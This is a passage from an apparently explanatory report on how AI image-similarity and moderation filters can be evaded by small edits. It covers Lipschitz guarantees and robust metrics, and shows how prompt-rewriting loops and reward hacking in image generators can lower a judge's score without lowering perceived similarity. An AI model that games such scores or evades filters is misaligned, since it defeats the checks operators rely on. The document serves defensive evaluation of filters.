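Many misses are accidents, but some people will deliberately try to get a harmful picture past a filter. An output filter is partly protected because it checks the picture before the user can edit it. Edits matter more when users upload pictures for a model to change, or when a website later checks what people post. A similar problem can arise without bad intent when a developer's own program searches for pictures with low similarity scores.

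### Two ways a score and a viewer can part

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of failure. Excessive sensitivity means that the score changes even though people see the same thing. The striped shoe might score 0.80 for similarity to the famous company's shoe, then 0.40 after an edit too faint for anyone to notice. Excessive invariance means that the score stays the same even though people see something different. If a small logo is added to a plain shoe, shoppers may believe that the company made it, but a score based on the whole picture may hardly change.

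A filter for perceived harm can miss images that viewers find harmful and flag images that they don't, because the harm depends on what viewers perceive, while the filter computes its score from pixels. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) reports that people have made images whose hateful message viewers can see but moderation models mostly fail to detect.

Making a score more stable reduces the first failure but can worsen the second. Suppose the size of an edit is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the picture's color values, which run from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Brightening all of them by 0.1 is an edit of size 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, and people still see the same shoe. Adding a logo of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each of its 1,200 values by 0.5 is an edit of about size 17, and it may change which company people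 think of. A filter whose score stayed the same for every edit up to size 39 would also give the same score with or without the logo.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on pictures of handwritten digits. One model was guaranteed to classify 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. The researchers made edits within that limit that changed which digit people saw. The model's answers then matched people's on 60% of the pictures edited by a program and 12% of those edited by a person. The model kept its old answer, as the guarantee required, after the right answer had changed. Digits are much simpler than product photographs, and no current model has such a strong guarantee for photographs.

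A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance measure always placed pictures that people label alike closer together than pictures they label differently. A program could then classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labeled neighbor, so an operator with such a measure would already have a perfect filter.

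### How far a small edit can move a score

Some metrics limit how much an edit of a given size can change the score. Let *F*(*x*) be the similarity score of picture *x*, and suppose the filter flags *x* when *F*(*x*) is above the threshold *t*. Suppose also that for every edit *δ* of size ‖*δ*‖,

|*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ *L*‖*δ*‖.

Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. If the picture's score clears the threshold by a margin *m*, then *F*(*x*) = *t* + *m*, and after the edit

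*F*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *t* + *m* − *L*‖*δ*‖.

The right-hand side stays above *t* as long as ‖*δ*‖ < *m*/*L*, so an edit smaller than *m*/*L* can't push the picture across the threshold, however the edit was found. By the same argument, an edit that small can't cause a false alarm on a harmless picture that scores *m* below the threshold.

If the striped shoe scores 0.80, the threshold is 0.60 and *L* is 1, no edit smaller than 0.20 can get the shoe past the filter. But an edit of size 0.20 is very small. Changing every color value in a 224 × 224 picture by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, is an edit of size 1.5, more than seven times the limit, and nobody would notice it. Brightening the picture by 0.1 is almost 200 times the limit.

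Cropping, rotating or recoloring a picture also changes most of its values, so these edits usually fall far outside the guarantee even though the shoe still looks like the same shoe. The score may stay about the same after such edits, but the operator can only find out by testing.

The guarantee also depends on knowing a small enough *L*. A developer can always calculate an *L* by multiplying the constants of a network's layers, but the result is usually much too high. Ten layers that can each double a difference give *L* = 1,024, which would shrink the limit for the shoe from 0.20 to 0.0002.

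Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that such a guarantee shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. For example, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, protect perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints that stay similar when a picture changes slightly. With their defense, a hash called C-PDQ resisted every attack they tried and had a guarantee against edits up to about 0.30. But it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, and a filter that flags everything resists evasion without being able to tell pictures apart.

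### What robust metrics guarantee and what they cost

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents a robust version of LPIPS, a metric that compares pictures using a neural network's features. During training, a program searched for small changes to the pictures that would most disturb the metric, and the metric learned to match people's choices despite them. On patches without such changes, agreement with raters fell from 74.6% to 70.9% for one group of distortions and changed by less than half a percentage point for the other five. On patches with them, agreement usually rose by a few points. This training does not guarantee robustness, because it covers only the changes the program found.

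Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, built a metric with a guarantee. They used layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, and scaled every embedding *f*(*x*) to length 1. The distance from a reference picture *r* is *d*(*x*, *r*) = 1 − *f*(*x*)·*f*(*r*), so

|*d*(*x* + *δ*, *r*) − *d*(*x*, *r*)| = |(*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*))·*f*(*r*)| ≤ ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ ‖*δ*‖.

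The first inequality holds because *f*(*r*) has length 1, and the second because of the layers. LipSim therefore has *L* = 1, and the margin bound applies to it directly.

LipSim was trained first to reproduce the embeddings of DreamSim, the metric based on people's choices between generated pictures, and then on those choices directly. It agreed with raters 85.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. A more robust version agreed 82.9% of the time. In 66.4% of all cases, this version's choice was both correct and guaranteed not to change under edits up to 0.14. For edits up to 0.42, the share fell to 23.5%. These figures are for judging which of two pictures is closer to a reference, so they don't show how many pictures would be guaranteed to stay on the same side of a filter's threshold.

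Part of this drawback may come from the type of network used. DreamSim uses transformers, whose attention layers have no finite *L*. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design. Vision-language judges generally use attention too, so this method can't currently give them a useful guarantee.

Randomized smoothing, which Sun and colleagues use, works with any model. It adds random noise to the pictures many times and takes the majority decision, which gives a guarantee with a stated level of confidence. The method would be impractical for CopyJudge, which judges copyright using several copies of GPT-4o, because 1,000 runs at 88.7 seconds each would take about a day per pair.

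In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues take a newer approach that gives up the guarantee but keeps most of the agreement. They retrained CLIP so that a slightly altered picture would keep nearly the same embedding as the original, then tuned the result on DreamSim's ratings. They tested several metrics on DreamSim's data, using the most damaging edits they could find up to size 3. An edit of that size could change every value in a 224 × 224 picture by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

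| Metric | Agreement with raters | Agreement after the edits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.9% | None |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 26.9% | None |
| LipSim, more robust version | 85.1% | 53.1% | For very small edits |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on ratings | 95.3% | 81.6% | None |

The robust CLIP model's agreement with raters was less than one percentage point below DreamSim's. Before tuning, the robust model agreed with raters 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the original CLIP. Croce and colleagues suggest that robust training makes a model rely more on meaningful features such as shape.

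But agreement with raters doesn't reveal all of a metric's drawbacks. In a test of separating pornographic pictures from harmless ones, the robust CLIP model recognized 88.6% of the harmless pictures before it was tuned on ratings and 78.4% afterward. An operator should therefore test a robust metric on the task the filter will perform.

Making a detector more robust to deliberate edits can also make it less robust to ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues' defense cut the success rate of attackers who knew the whole system from 98.6% to 11.8%, averaged over eight hashes. But with the defense, SSCD, Meta's copy detector, missed 23.6% of copies with ordinary edits, up from 0.5%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. If cropped copies are much more common than deliberate attacks, the defense could increase the total number of misses.

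### The same gap without an adversary

Liu and colleagues use CopyJudge to change pictures as well as to judge them. A language model rewrites the prompt, the generator draws a new picture, and CopyJudge scores it. The process repeats until the score falls below a threshold or the program reaches its limit, which was ten rounds in one test. The researchers then report success as a fall in CopyJudge's average score:

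| Pictures | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized training pictures, Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.869 | 0.468 |
| Cartoon characters named in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.810 | 0.450 |
| Artworks named in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.760 | 0.417 |
| Cartoon characters not named, DALL·E 3 | 0.783 | 0.547 |
| Artworks not named, DALL·E 3 | 0.697 | 0.431 |

These figures show that the search lowered its target score, but not how much less similar the pictures looked to people. Suppose ten rewrites produce ten pictures that people find equally similar to the original, and CopyJudge scores them 0.80 on average, with a typical random error of 0.10. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 0.65, so a program that kept the lowest-scoring picture would report an improvement of about 0.15 on average, even though viewers saw none.

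Random errors of that size couldn't explain all of the drops in the table, but consistent errors might. If CopyJudge scores some kind of likeness too low, a search for low scores will tend to find pictures with that kind of likeness. This could have happened here, because in its largest detection test CopyJudge missed more than half of the pairs that people had rated 4 or 5.

The comparison with other methods has the same weakness. Negative prompts reduced the score for unnamed cartoon characters only to 0.710, but that method never used CopyJudge's scores to improve its results. The researchers also used CopyJudge to find the starting prompts for DALL·E 3, aiming for pictures that scored above 0.8. Some of those scores would have been high by luck, so new pictures would tend to score lower even if the prompts were not rewritten.

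The rewriting probably removed many likenesses, and Liu and colleagues publish some before-and-after examples. But selected examples can't show the average change, and the researchers acknowledge that a shortage of labeled data makes it hard to fully evaluate how well CopyJudge matches human judgment.

People who train image generators face a similar problem, which they call reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. A second automatic score may not reveal it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used scores for beauty, human preference and fidelity to the prompt are all poor at detecting visual artifacts.

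Only people's answers can establish that perceived similarity fell. Those answers should come from a separate panel of people who did not guide the search, because a search can also exploit the quirks of the raters who guided it. Each panel member would compare the protected work with either the first picture or the final one, without knowing which. If 70% called the first picture very similar and 65% said the same of the final one, perceived similarity would have fallen by five percentage points, however far CopyJudge's score had dropped.

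Such a panel could cost about $20. Five answers about each of the 200 memorized pictures before rewriting, and five after, would make 2,000 answers, and each DreamSim judgment cost about one cent.

Other researchers have run checks of this kind. *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on training image generators with learned scores, had people compare pictures from before and after training without knowing which were which. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, people judged whether each picture infringed. Rewriting the prompt, adding a negative prompt and asking for an original creation together cut infringement by 98% compared with just naming the character. A reduction judged by people is better evidence than a fall in CopyJudge's score. But the researchers chose the wording of their instructions partly by the infringement rates it produced,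 so the reduction might be smaller for new characters.

### What each defense can cover

| Defense | Can cover | Can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Faint edits similar to those in training, or every edit below *m*/*L* if the metric has a guarantee | Many large, natural-looking edits, and changes that people notice but the score ignores |
| Several dissimilar detectors | Pictures that only some of the detectors miss | Mistakes that all of them make |
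| Human audits | Both kinds of divergence, including new ones | Likenesses that the reviewers don't recognize, and most pictures outside the sample |
| Held-out judges | Improvements that exist only in the optimized score | Mistakes that the held-out judge shares with the optimized one |

Croce and colleagues tested a combination of two detectors, one made by LAION, which compiles image datasets, and one based on their robust CLIP model. After an attack, the LAION detector caught 28.2% of the pornographic pictures, the robust one caught 82.8%, and the combination caught 91.0%. On unaltered harmless pictures, their false alarm rates were 1.8%, 7.8%, and 10.4%, respectively. When the researchers altered harmless pictures to look unsafe to a detector, the combination wrongly flagged 90.7% of them. Few people would want to alter their own pictures this way, but a 10.4% false alarm rate on ordinary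 pictures would already be a serious problem.

The benefit of adding detectors depends on how often they fail together. If two detectors each miss 20% of harmful pictures independently, only 4% will get past both, but if they miss the same pictures, the second adds nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An operator who combines the two best detectors may therefore get less protection than expected.

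Even different kinds of judges can share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automatic grading, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. Checking whether the judges agree won't reveal such errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that share a consistent error leave no contradiction to find.

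For resemblance, it makes more sense to combine detectors that examine different things, such as a logo detector, a whole-picture metric and a judge that compares named features. A specialized detector can also fill a known gap. Chen and Soydaner's detector for hidden hateful messages, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on its test pictures.

A held-out judge has the same limits as a second detector, but it's an easy first check on a method like CopyJudge's rewriting. *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), which had models recreate pictures through dialogue, kept Claude 4.5 Sonnet out of the experiment and used it as an independent judge of similarity. People also rated all 140 attempts, so the researchers could check the judge's scores against human ratings. A held-out judge stays independent only while nobody optimizes for its score. If a developer tries twenty rewriting methods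 and keeps the one that the judge scores best, the judge is no longer independent and the developer needs a new one.

Human audits are the only defense in the table that measures perception directly. Deliberate evasion is rare, so a random sample of pictures that passed the filter may contain none. An operator should therefore also audit pictures from accounts that have triggered many flags. Reviewers should see each picture at the size and in the setting where other people would see it, and report what they notice before learning the filter's score.
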